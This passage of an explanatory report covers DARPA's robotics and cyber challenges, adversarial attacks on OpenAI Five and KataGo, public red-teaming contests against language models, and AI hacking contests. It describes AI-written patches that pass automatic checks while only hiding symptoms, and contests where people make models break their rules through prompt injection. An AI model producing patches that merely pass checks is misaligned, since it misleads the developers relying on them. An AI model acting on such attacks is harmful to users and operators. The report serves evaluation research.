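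Predicting a fall was harder while the robot was walking, because the capture point moves around a lot, and WPI-CMU switched fall detection off while the robot got out of the car. The team also went so slowly that its first run ended only about 30 seconds before the limit, and a single reset would have kept it from completing at least one task. Since only a team's better run counted, WPI-CMU gained nothing in the ranking from performing almost identically on both days.

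It is also unclear how much of the success came from going slowly. When a fall would not end the run, IHMC's robot walked faster and fell less often. IHMC had a similar alarm, which beeped when the robot's capture point moved about 2 cm out of place and stopped the arms at 4 cm. Atkeson and colleagues report that the alarm made IHMC's operators less anxious. Both teams' experience is clearer evidence for automatic stops than for a slow pace.

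### What outside observers found

DARPA also paid for a study by researchers who were not competing, *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017). They observed all 23 robots on the course and, with permission, the operators of 20 teams in their control rooms. They divided the tasks into smaller steps, recorded attempts, times and serious incidents, and compared the results with how each team controlled its robot. Because they watched the runs themselves, they did not have to rely on the teams' own accounts of their failures.

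Boston Engineering (2022), which led the evaluation, gives the clearest figures on falls. Seven teams had robots that could take up a stable stance, such as kneeling on wheels, that did not require active balancing. These robots fell in 2.4% of attempts to move around and in none of their attempts to handle objects. The other 16 robots fell in 10.3% of attempts to move around and 6.7% of attempts to handle objects. At a 10.3% fall rate, a robot that makes eight moves has a 58% chance of falling at least once.

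The researchers describe these differences as statistically significant, but their test understates the uncertainty because it treated every attempt as independent, even though many came from the same few robots. A stable body also did not guarantee success. Five of the seven stable robots scored highly, but the other two scored nothing, while IHMC's two-legged Atlas earned all eight points.

The study found little connection between autonomy and success, even though DARPA had restricted communications to favour autonomous robots. Some newspapers in Japan had blamed the Japanese teams' disappointing results on a lack of autonomy. Atkeson and colleagues also found that the teams used autonomy in similar ways. Typically, an operator marked an object such as a valve on the screen, and the robot worked out how to reach it and carried out a prepared movement. Every robot combined some autonomy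 with some remote control, so the results can't show how a fully autonomous robot would have done.

How well the operators and the robot worked together seems to have mattered more. Among teams with a lot of training, those that previewed movements in simulation were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. This is a correlation, and better teams may have been more likely to build preview tools. Previews could also be wrong when the data was old. In some cases a robot made all the movements for gripping the valve with its hand beside the wheel instead of around it.

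The teams were poor judges of their own chances. The evaluators predicted each team's score in the finals from what they had learned at the 2013 trials, and came within one point for 71% of the teams. The teams' own predictions were right only 45% of the time, against 31% for random guesses. Observations from the earlier public event were evidently a better guide to performance in the finals than many teams' practice at home.

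The surprise task in the finals was also a limited test of adaptability, because teams knew the two possible tasks in advance. They had to practise both, since they learned which one they would face only the day before. The task was to pull down a lever on the first day and to move a plug from one socket to another on the second. The plug took 11 minutes and 25 seconds on average, about twice as long as the lever. Serious incidents other than falls and resets occurred in 29.6% of attempts with the plug, compared with 14.3% with the lever. When a robot dropped the plug, its team gave up on that attempt, and the evaluators never saw a robot try to pick it up again. Boston Engineering argues that future contests should vary the size, position and order of objects, because teams had built their methods around exact dimensions.

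### Was the contest a bust?

In a Popular Science article written about a month after the finals, the journalist Erik Sofge called the competition a failure and accused DARPA of making the tasks much easier than it had promised. The Wikipedia article *DARPA Robotics Challenge* lists the original tasks, so readers can check the accusation.

| Task announced at the start | What robots did in 2015 |
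|---|---|
| Drive a utility vehicle | Drove a vehicle, usually modified, after people had placed them in it |
| Travel across rubble | Met no rubble between the vehicle and the door |
| Remove debris blocking an entryway | Crossed either cinder blocks or eight pieces of debris inside |
| Open a door and enter a building | The same |
| Climb an industrial ladder and cross a walkway | Climbed four stairs |
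| Break through a concrete panel with a tool | Cut a hole in a sheet of drywall |
| Find and close a valve near a leaking pipe | Turned the only valve on the course |
| Connect a fire hose and turn on a valve | Pulled a lever or moved a plug |

Sofge was right about the individual tasks. Even the plug was a prop without prongs, held in place by magnets. The debris was so light that heavy wheeled robots pushed through it. The winning team complained that this was too easy, because it had prepared its robot to clear the pieces by hand. DARPA had always warned that the rules might change, but nearly all the changes made the tasks easier.

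DARPA also relaxed its rule about falls. Gill Pratt, who ran the programme, said three months before the finals that robots would have to get up by themselves, but later allowed teams to lift them and take a penalty. Sofge objected that this rewarded fragile robots, and noted that no team had rehearsed falling and getting up without a safety rope. *No Falls, No Resets* supports the criticism. IHMC and WPI-CMU skipped most tasks in the final rehearsal, where ropes were banned, because they feared that a fall would ruin their robots. WPI-CMU's robot had never climbed a full set of stairs before the finals because the team's safety rig at home was not tall enough.

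The 2015 finals had easier tasks than the first trials in December 2013, but they were harder to complete because they demanded much more reliability, which most robots lacked. At the trials, robots attempted the ladder and the hose, but they had up to 30 minutes for each task, safety ropes to catch them and cables to supply their power. At the finals, they had an hour for all the tasks and no ropes, and they went from one task to the next with damaged parts and partly drained batteries.

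Sofge compared the challenge to the desert race of 2004, which no vehicle finished but which led to much better results a year later. He urged DARPA to hold another, tougher contest in which every robot would have to fall and get up again. Atkeson and colleagues also expected dramatic improvements from further contests. DARPA did not hold another Robotics Challenge, so nobody found out whether a second attempt would have brought similar progress.

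### What the fall videos left out

Many people knew the finals only from clips of robots falling over. A compilation by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had 1.4 million views in its first month, and one that DARPA released had 140,000. Atkeson and colleagues called these videos a lost opportunity, because they entertained people without explaining why the robots fell or showing what the robots could do.

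Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, had made a similar complaint in Robohub two days after the finals. The 2013 trials had produced few good fall videos because ropes caught the robots. The 2015 clips therefore did not show that the robots had improved, and the falls were visible partly because DARPA had made the test more realistic. Templeton also noted that the robots needed much less remote control than they had 18 months earlier. The restricted connection forced part of that change, but three teams still completed the course under that restriction.

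The videos' effect on public understanding is hard to judge, because view counts do not show what viewers concluded and the other evidence is anecdotal. Templeton saw people joke that they did not need to fear robot overlords yet. Sofge's father-in-law had learned only that the Pentagon had held a contest where robots fell down. Spectators in Pomona seem to have reacted differently, cheering when a robot opened a door and groaning in sympathy when one fell.

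Laboratory videos can make robots look more capable than they are, as Behnke warned in 2006. Atkeson and colleagues admitted that their field had published many convincing videos of robots, but that most of these robots performed poorly when somebody else controlled the test. They judged that no robot in the finals could have coped with the real Fukushima site. Among the robots whose teams attempted every task, they thought only CHIMP and their own would have been useful, or perhaps even survived, without people to rescue them. Both came from Carnegie Mellon teams, so they had a stake in this judgment, but anyone can check in the videos which robots people had to pick up.

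## What went wrong when AI systems hunted software flaws unattended for six days?

At the Robotics Challenge, people could pick up a fallen robot. DARPA allowed no such help in its two contests for systems that find and repair software security flaws, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016 and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) of 2025. A system that stopped working had to recover by itself or stay down. Breakdowns hit the 2016 winner and most of the 2025 finalists. In 2025, they seem to have affected the scores more than skill at finding flaws did.

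### The winner that stopped playing

The Cyber Grand Challenge was an automated version of "capture the flag", a game in which hackers attack one another's programs while defending their own. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records that seven systems played 96 rounds over about nine hours on 4 August 2016. All seven received the same programs, without the source code, and had to find flaws, write exploits (inputs that let an attacker take control of a program) and replace their own copies with repaired ones. The systems had no network connection to the outside world, and a robotic arm carried discs of data out to the scorers.

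A security researcher who writes as fuzyll later worked out the scoring and analysed DARPA's raw data. According to fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, a system's score for each program in each round was

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a program was offline, slow or missing features. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 as the system's exploits worked against more rivals. A system that did nothing therefore earned 200 of a possible 400 points for a program that no rival exploited, and 100 for one that a rival did. Repairs were risky because installing one took the program offline for the next round and could slow it down.

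Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, took an early lead and then stopped submitting anything. In *The Hacker Mind Podcast* (Vamosi), its builders recall seeing that Mayhem was sending no network traffic but still drawing a lot of power. They asked DARPA to reboot it. Officials checked their own equipment, found no fault and refused, because the rules required full autonomy. Mayhem had apparently fallen behind on incoming data and was sending answers for rounds that had already ended. The team never established why, partly because it had kept few logs. One member suspected a fault that appeared only after many hours, since the team had never rehearsed a run that long.

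Mayhem still won, with 270,042 points to the runner-up's 262,036. According to the round-by-round scores, after 40 rounds Mayhem was about 11,900 points ahead of what an idle system would have earned. It did not beat the idle score in any later round, and near the end it matched that score exactly for 24 rounds in a row. So the news report that Mayhem scored zero in several later rounds was wrong, and Mayhem lost few points in the breakdown because few exploits were in play. By fuzyll's estimate, a system that did nothing all day would have scored 258,500 points and come third, a place worth $750,000. That estimate may be too high, because some exploits that failed against rivals' repaired programs might have worked on a system that repaired nothing.

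Mayhem then entered the human capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. DARPA (2016) announced that it was the first machine invited to compete. The tournament's organisers, LegitBS (2016), placed it last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, close to the 14th team's 73,368 but far below the winner's 113,555. David Brumley (2018), ForAllSecure's chief executive, wrote in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

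This was an imperfect test of machine against human. Members of Mayhem's team told Vamosi that the organisers had built their own version of DARPA's infrastructure, which swapped the sender and receiver in its records of network traffic. People noticed the mistake and mentally reversed the labels. Mayhem could not use the records until an engineer spent a night changing its code, which the tournament's looser rules allowed. Mayhem did, however, exploit one flaw that the winning team had found but considered too awkward to exploit.

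### Six days without human help

In 2023, DARPA launched a new contest that used real open-source programs instead of specially written ones and let the systems use large language models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. Its scored round began on 26 June 2025, and DARPA announced the results on 8 August. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that came second, reports that the rules prohibited human interaction.

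Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. They studied the source code of all seven systems and the organisers' database, and consulted every team. The group includes members of the winning team, two other finalists and the company that ran the contest, so it had excellent access but also a stake in how the contest looks.

The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in the 48 scored projects, which were based on 24 programs, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Most of the flaws imitated past ones, but the organisers wrote them afresh so that they could not have been in the models' training data. In 32 projects, the systems had to examine a recent change to a program, and in the other 16 they had to search the whole program.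 The systems had six hours for the first kind and 12 for the second, and could receive up to eight projects at once, according to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

### How the scoring worked

The scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), set out four ways to earn points.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof: an input that triggers the flaw and makes the program fail | Up to 2 |
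| Patch: a change to the code that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | Up to 6 |
| Report assessment: a judgment on whether an automated warning about a flaw is correct | Up to 1 |
| Bundle: a correct link between a proof, a patch and a warning about the same flaw | Up to 7, or a loss of the same size if the link is wrong |

Proofs, patches and assessments lost value with time. The organisers multiplied their points by

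τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

so an immediate answer earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. Suppose that a system submitted a proof and a patch for the same flaw halfway through, when τ was 0.75. It earned 1.5 points for the proof and 4.5 for the patch. A bundle linking the two was worth half their combined value, or another 3 points, for a total of 9. Patches mattered most, because a developer gains more from a repair than from news of another fault.

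Finally, the organisers multiplied a team's total on each project by an accuracy factor:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the team's submissions on that project that were correct. The rule penalized occasional mistakes only lightly. A team lost about 0.01% of its points if 90% of its submissions were correct, 6% if half were, 13% if 40% were, and 41% if 20% were.

To earn credit, a patch had to stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers had produced for that flaw, so each team's crashing inputs also tested its rivals' patches. A team using only its own tests would have had fewer chances to discover that a patch was incomplete.

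### How Theori lost second place

The accuracy factor decided who came second. The scores in the table come from Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides DARPA presented in August 2025. The numbers of flaws found and the spending come from Kim and colleagues, whose counts date from when DARPA still listed 70 known flaws instead of 63.

| Team | Flaws found | Points before accuracy penalties | Final score | Money spent |
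|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 393.2 | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 220.0 | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 34 | 227.0 | 210.7 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 167.2 | 153.7 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 136.0 | 135.9 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 105.4 | 105.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 10.7 | 9.6 | $7,800 |

Theori, a security company, was seven points ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties and almost nine points behind afterwards. Second place paid $3 million and third place $1.5 million. Only 20 of the 63 patches that counted towards Theori's accuracy were correct. Zhang and colleagues found that most of its wrong patches came in bursts on one or two projects, probably because the system generated patches in parallel without checking well enough for duplicates.

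Applying the factor project by project could help or hurt a team. Theori, which was right in 44% of its submissions, lost 7.2% of its score, but would have lost 9.5% if the organisers had applied the formula to its whole score. Fuzzing Brain was right more often, in 54% of its submissions, but lost 8.1% instead of 4.6%.

The penalty seems fair, since somebody has to review every wrong patch. If anything, it was mild, because Theori lost only 7% of its points for a patching record that few open-source developers would tolerate.

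### Most of the gap came from breakdowns

Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung Research, scored 79% more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues conclude that system stability accounts for most of the difference between the teams. The organisers released the projects in seven phases, and Team Atlanta scored in all of them. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits' score levelled off after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. Lacrosse did almost nothing after the early phases.

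A Wireshark project in the third phase most likely caused the trouble at Trail of Bits and Theori. Wireshark came with 47 harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs to one part of a larger program. Each harness took up about 20.9 GB once built, so the whole set needed roughly 1 TB of disk space. A system that did not manage its disks carefully could fill them and crash. Theori's system also seems to have been slow to clean up old projects, since it was still reporting language-model activity on first-phase projects during the third phase.

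These are hypotheses, because the teams chose which telemetry to upload (the record a system sends of what it did during a run). For other failures, the teams themselves supplied the explanation:

- Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and could not recover. The system had sent in more than 1,200 proofs, all for the same planted flaw.
- 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 flaws, almost as many as the winner, but a bug in the way it submitted patches cost it most of its patch points. It earned 14 points for patches, against Team Atlanta's 171, and came sixth.
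- Shellphish set its language-model budget wrongly, among other faults. It spent $2,900 of the $50,000 available.

Team Atlanta's system also had a serious failure. It did nothing useful on the projects based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, which contained seven planted flaws. The failure was silent because the system kept signaling that it was running, but it did not spread to other projects. Kim and colleagues had required that a failure on one project not interrupt the rest, and had given each project its own set of machines. This isolation looks like a better explanation for the team's win than any single method of finding flaws.

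The organisers had tried to prevent such breakdowns by holding three unscored rehearsals between April and June 2025, which grew from two projects to 30. The last rehearsal, like the final, gave teams up to eight projects at a time, but the final had more than 50 in total. Either these faults went undetected in the rehearsals or the teams introduced them afterwards. Mayhem's builders had suspected in 2016 that their own rehearsals were too short.

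Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the contest with every system working properly, so they cannot say exactly how many points were lost to the breakdowns. But the choice of projects supports their conclusion. Wireshark, the internet proxy Shadowsocks and the Linux component systemd contained 21 of the 63 planted flaws. The organisers made most of these easy to find because they wanted to test patching and the ability to tell similar flaws apart. All 21 came in the third phase or later, so only systems that were still running could score on them.

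Team Atlanta also spent 2.6 times as much as Trail of Bits, which might explain its higher score, but the effect of spending is hard to separate from that of stability because a system that stops working also stops spending. Fuzzing Brain spent almost twice as much as Trail of Bits and came fourth. A low score may therefore reflect an outage, a risky strategy or weak ability, and the scoreboard cannot show which.

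### What standard tools could do in the laboratory

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tried some standard techniques on all 63 flaws to find out which ones the finalists should have been able to handle. To find flaws, they used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. They fuzzed each relevant harness three times, for up to six hours each time, and counted a flaw as solvable if any run found it.

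Two AI agents wrote the repairs. MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Team Atlanta's system, searches the code and writes patches. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Each could write up to nine patches per flaw. The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended in October 2024, before the organisers created the final's projects.

| Technique | Flaws handled, out of 63 |
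|---|---|
| Fuzzing (finding) | 34 |
| MultiRetrieval (repairing) | 31 |
| Claude Code (repairing) | 33 |

Each technique handled about half of the flaws. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying these techniques reliably under contest conditions would have placed in the top three.

The scoring rules show how demanding this claim is. If such a system submitted its answers, on average, halfway through the time allowed, it would earn 51 points for proving 34 flaws and another 7.5 for each one it also repaired and bundled. To pass Theori's 210.7 points, it would need to repair and bundle about 22 of the 34. That is plausible, since many of the flaws were textbook cases with well-known repairs.

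But the job was much easier in the laboratory. The researchers fuzzed only harnesses they knew led to a flaw, whereas the finalists had to cover about 300. The patching agents received crashing inputs from the organisers, so they did not have to find any. Neither technique had to share machines with dozens of other tasks. In the final, Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw, and on one Wireshark flaw it spent most of that time building the program. One of the system's agents, MultiRetrieval, repaired the same flaw in the laboratory. The laboratory results are therefore good evidence that the planted flaws were not especially hard, but "reliably" is a very demanding condition, and none of the seven teams fully met it.

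### Where the finalists did better, and where they missed easy flaws

Together, the finalists found 22 flaws that the laboratory fuzzing missed, and six of the seven teams found at least seven such flaws each. The fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java. Some flaws appear only when the input has a specific format, such as a valid PDF containing a particular form or data that the program must first decompress. Fuzzing's random changes almost never produce such input, but a language model can work out the format from the source code and write a short script to generate it.

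Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in projects where the systems had to examine a recent change, which narrowed the search. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain used little more than basic fuzzing and language models, yet all three found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. This suggests that the language models accounted for the additional finds, although Zhang and colleagues did not test the systems without them.

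At the same time, the finalists missed flaws that ordinary fuzzing could find. Many of these misses came from small mismatches between a system and the software it was testing:

- One flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but some systems ran it once, saw no crash and threw away a valid proof.
- A flaw in the video decoder dav1d showed up only with a particular error detector. Several teams had included that detector, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.
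- Shadowsocks had five similar flaws in one function, a few lines apart. Some systems took them for duplicates and reported too few.

An engineer who noticed any of these problems could fix it quickly, but the finalists' engineers were not allowed to intervene, so a system could keep losing points to the same mistake for six days. In ordinary use somebody would usually step in, so the contest is a better guide to how these systems perform unattended and probably understates how useful they are to a team that supervises them.

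### Patches that passed the tests but were wrong

The laboratory experiment also showed that automatic checks can pass patches that experts reject. The checks tested whether each patched program could be built, no longer crashed on the known input and passed its functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that had passed and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). These rates are close to METR's estimate for ordinary software repairs.

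Some patches hid the symptom without fixing its cause. For example, an agent might stop an infinite loop by limiting the number of repetitions. Other patches closed one route to the flaw and left another open. Several changed the program's behaviour in ways that its tests did not cover. One repair to libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. A repair to systemd introduced a memory leak by removing an instruction that freed memory.

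These mistakes are more serious in security than in most programming. A developer who accepts a patch that blocks only the known attack may stop looking for the underlying flaw, which an attacker can still exploit by finding another way to reach it.

The best finalists seem to have done better than the laboratory agents. Of the patches that counted towards accuracy, 16% of Team Atlanta's and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. All 11 of Shellphish's were correct, but it had filtered its patches strictly and submitted few. The comparison is rough, because the finalists' figures can also include patches that failed to build, and each team patched a different set of flaws. Still, the more accurate systems all checked their patches by testing them against several crashing inputs, fuzzing the repaired program for a few minutes, or having a language model criticise the repair. Running any of these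 checks costs little compared with paying an expert.

Seven of the Java flaws were not repaired by any finalist or by either laboratory agent, and four of those were infinite loops. The agents relied heavily on crash reports to locate a fault, and a program that hangs leaves much less information than one that crashes.

### Real flaws, and what happened next

The finalists also found 25 previously unknown flaws that nobody had planted, in ten open-source projects, and patched 12 of them. Every team found at least one, even Lacrosse. The count rose during later analysis from the 18 listed in Carney's slides in August 2025. These discoveries are the contest's most convincing result because they don't depend on the organisers' ability to invent realistic flaws. A benchmark with a fixed answer key would miss them, since its authors can't include flaws they don't know about.

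DARPA's cost figure is less convincing. The slides give about $152 per successful task, where a task could be a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle. But the teams spent about $359,000 in total, and the accuracy figures that Zhang and colleagues publish imply that only about 430 submissions scored, which is more than $800 each. The $152 figure presumably includes successful duplicates, such as Lacrosse's 1,200 proofs of one flaw, which are of little use.

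The finalists had to release their systems as open source, but other people cannot easily run them. The teams built the systems for large clusters of cloud machines, with hundreds of dollars to spend on each project, while many open-source developers have one computer and almost no budget. OSS-CRS, a project from a Georgia Tech laboratory, is adapting this kind of system for wider use.

Zhang and colleagues mention the "striking performance" of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, and of newer coding agents in finding and repairing flaws. Their laboratory figures come from a model released in February 2025 and probably understate what a single agent can do now. Repeating the experiment with current models would not settle the question, because the organisers have been publishing the contest's projects. Newer models may have seen the planted flaws and their repairs in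 training.

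## What do human opponents find that fixed tests do not?

The flaws that DARPA's organisers planted for the AI Cyber Challenge stayed the same whatever the systems did. A human opponent can watch how a system behaves, look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Games provide the clearest evidence of how much this matters.

### A champion plays the public

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2 by two games to nil. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls a "hero" with special abilities. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the program learned over ten months by playing against itself, with older versions as opponents in a fifth of the games. OpenAI limited the match to 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

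Two wins against one team are little evidence of how a program would do against others, and OpenAI already knew that clever players could exploit its earlier one-against-one program. OpenAI (2019) therefore invited anyone to play OpenAI Five online from 18 to 21 April to find out whether people could reliably beat it.

OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, and without them the win rate is 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in a total of 42 games.

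A few teams won repeatedly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. If every team had had the average 0.6% chance of winning each game, the odds of winning three in a row would have been about one in five million. Engadget's numbers conflict slightly with those of Berner and colleagues, because they leave only 23 wins for the other 25 winning teams. One count may be wrong, or the two sources may have defined a team differently.

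These teams may simply have been very good at Dota. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that 63% of the players who beat the program held the game's top rank. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found an easy exploit. But the public had only four days to look for weaknesses, and had to do so by playing whole games, which typically last about 45 minutes.

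In May and June 2019, OpenAI trained a second program, Rerun, with the final version of its methods. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. It was probably just a stronger player, but nobody could have predicted such a one-sided result from OpenAI Five's record against the public.

### How a poor Go player beat KataGo

A program can also lose to an opponent that is much weaker overall. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Like OpenAI Five, KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any human. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could check what KataGo's neural network would do in any position, but it could not see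 the network's internal values.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games it was losing under the scoring rules in use. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The researchers then gave KataGo a simple rule against ending games too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the repaired KataGo produced a new adversary that found a completely different weakness. KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring, and lets its opponent surround and capture them. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the stones.

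This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. Giving KataGo far more time to search helped, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million possibilities per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

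The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs, so no single ranking by strength can describe these results.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, the researcher then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly win.

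KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this and two other defences worked:

- KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary after training on the ring positions. The researchers then trained the adversary further, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%.
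- The researchers also put KataGo and an adversary through nine rounds in which each trained to beat the other. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to attacks it had already met. A newly trained adversary beat it 81% of the time, after using less than 5% as much computing power.
- Finally, they built a professional-level Go program around a different type of neural network, in case the original type was the cause. It had the same weakness.

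In the first two cases, the defended program withstood the old attack, which was a fixed test, but failed against an opponent that could adapt. A collection of known attacks is also a benchmark, and a system can learn to pass it while keeping the underlying weakness.

Unlike most real opponents, the adversaries could practise against an exact copy of KataGo as often as they liked. The second adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong Go programs it had not trained against. But the human expert also beat one of those programs, Leela Zero, so someone who understood the trick did not need to practise against an exact copy.

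### Why a high average offers little protection

A system's average win rate is weighted by how often it plays each opponent, just as a benchmark score is weighted by task. A system can win 99% of its games while losing every game to an opponent it meets 1% of the time, but its win rate would fall to zero if it played only that opponent.

An average win rate can make a predictable player look much better than one who can't be exploited. Suppose that 98% of rock-paper-scissors players always choose scissors. Someone who always chooses rock will win at least 98% of games against the whole group, but will lose every game to an opponent who notices the habit and chooses paper. Someone who chooses at random will win only a third of games, but no opponent can gain an advantage by studying them.

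Game theorists call this kind of weakness exploitability:

exploitability(π) = max u(σ, π) − v

Here π is the fixed strategy, and u(σ, π) is the average result an opponent gets by playing strategy σ against it. The maximum is over all the opponent's possible strategies, and v is the best result the opponent could expect against perfect play. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, then v is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. Always choosing rock has an exploitability of 1, and choosing at random has an exploitability of 0.

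Nobody can calculate this maximum for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. A successful adversary gives only a minimum for how exploitable KataGo is, and a failed search for exploits does not show that none exist. The public's failure to find an easy trick is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI Five was secure.

KataGo loses because it misjudges certain positions, not because it is predictable. Both Go players can see the whole board, so a perfect player could use the same strategy every time, and studying it would not help an opponent win. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of KataGo's errors, since a program that plays against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, which may never exploit the mistake.

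### Public contests to break language models

Developers of language models also look for weaknesses through red teaming, deliberately trying to make a system fail or break its rules. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examines six such exercises. In five, companies tested their own models, and the sixth covered several models at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. The company Gray Swan has since run larger public contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that offered cash prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored another, in which participants tried to make 13 models carry out 37 kinds of harmful behaviour. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers hid the models' names so that reputations would not affect which ones people attacked. *Beam Model Technical Report*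 (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. Success rates vary greatly with the task. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a separate ten-day contest in which about 98% of the 217 active participants solved the first challenge, but only about 34% solved the last.

These percentages are shares of people, who had days to keep trying. They do not give the chance that a single attack will work.

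### Hacking contests as a way to find hidden ability

Contests can also show that a model is more capable than a benchmark score suggests. A model's score depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and budget to get its best performance. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives an example from the authors' own organisation, Palisade Research. Earlier researchers had reported that AI could solve up to 40% of the tasks in one hacking benchmark. Palisade reached 92% with the same model after spending five weeks improving the set-up.

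Petrov and Volkov wondered whether outsiders could do this work faster if they competed for prizes. Palisade held "AI vs Humans" in March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests. Entrants had 48 hours to solve 20 tasks in code-breaking and software analysis. They proved they had solved a task by finding its "flag", a hidden piece of text. The AI agents had to work without human help.

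Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that one of its own agents would solve about half the tasks. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The fastest of those four was CAI, built by Alias Robotics. Palisade ranks it 20th, while *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), a paper by its builders, gives its final rank as 21st. CAI was in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, but only in the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one task.

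The builders also write that AI teams solved 95% of the tasks and top human teams solved 71%. The 71% figure cannot be true of the best human teams, since at least 19 finished ahead of CAI and must have solved at least as many tasks as it did.

The event is good evidence that Palisade had underestimated AI agents, but weaker evidence that it needed outsiders to find this out. Palisade's own entry, Claude Code with little more than a suitable prompt, solved 19 tasks. CAI, whose builders spent about 500 hours designing it, solved the same number, as did another entrant's agent that took 17 hours to design.

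The next contest provided better evidence for inviting outsiders. Cyber Apocalypse, a Hack The Box event held a week later, attracted 8,129 teams and had 62 tasks. CAI solved 20 of them and came 859th, while Palisade's Claude Code entry solved only five. About two-thirds of the tasks required an agent to interact with another machine over a network, and Palisade's set-up was not designed for this. The organisers of "AI vs Humans" had deliberately chosen tasks that an agent could solve on its own computer.

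CAI could also have done better than its result, because its builders stopped it after three hours, when it was in 22nd place. They gave the same explanation for its sixth place in an industrial security contest, where it was leading after seven hours and stopped after 24 of the 48 hours. The explanation is less convincing in that case, because CAI had not scored since about hour 20. It later won $50,000 in a contest for AI teams.

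Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that contests of separate puzzles are now "a solved game" for good AI agents, and that organisers should have teams attack and defend live systems instead. They have a commercial interest in the first claim, and they mention that people can steer CAI while it runs, so some of its later results may include human help. Their case for live opponents is stronger. In the company's own tests, reported in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), models scored about 70% on security questions but succeeded in only 20–40% of attack-and-defence exercises. The exercises differ from the questions in many ways besides having an opponent, so the gap does not measure the opponent's effect.

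### The same agent with a different model

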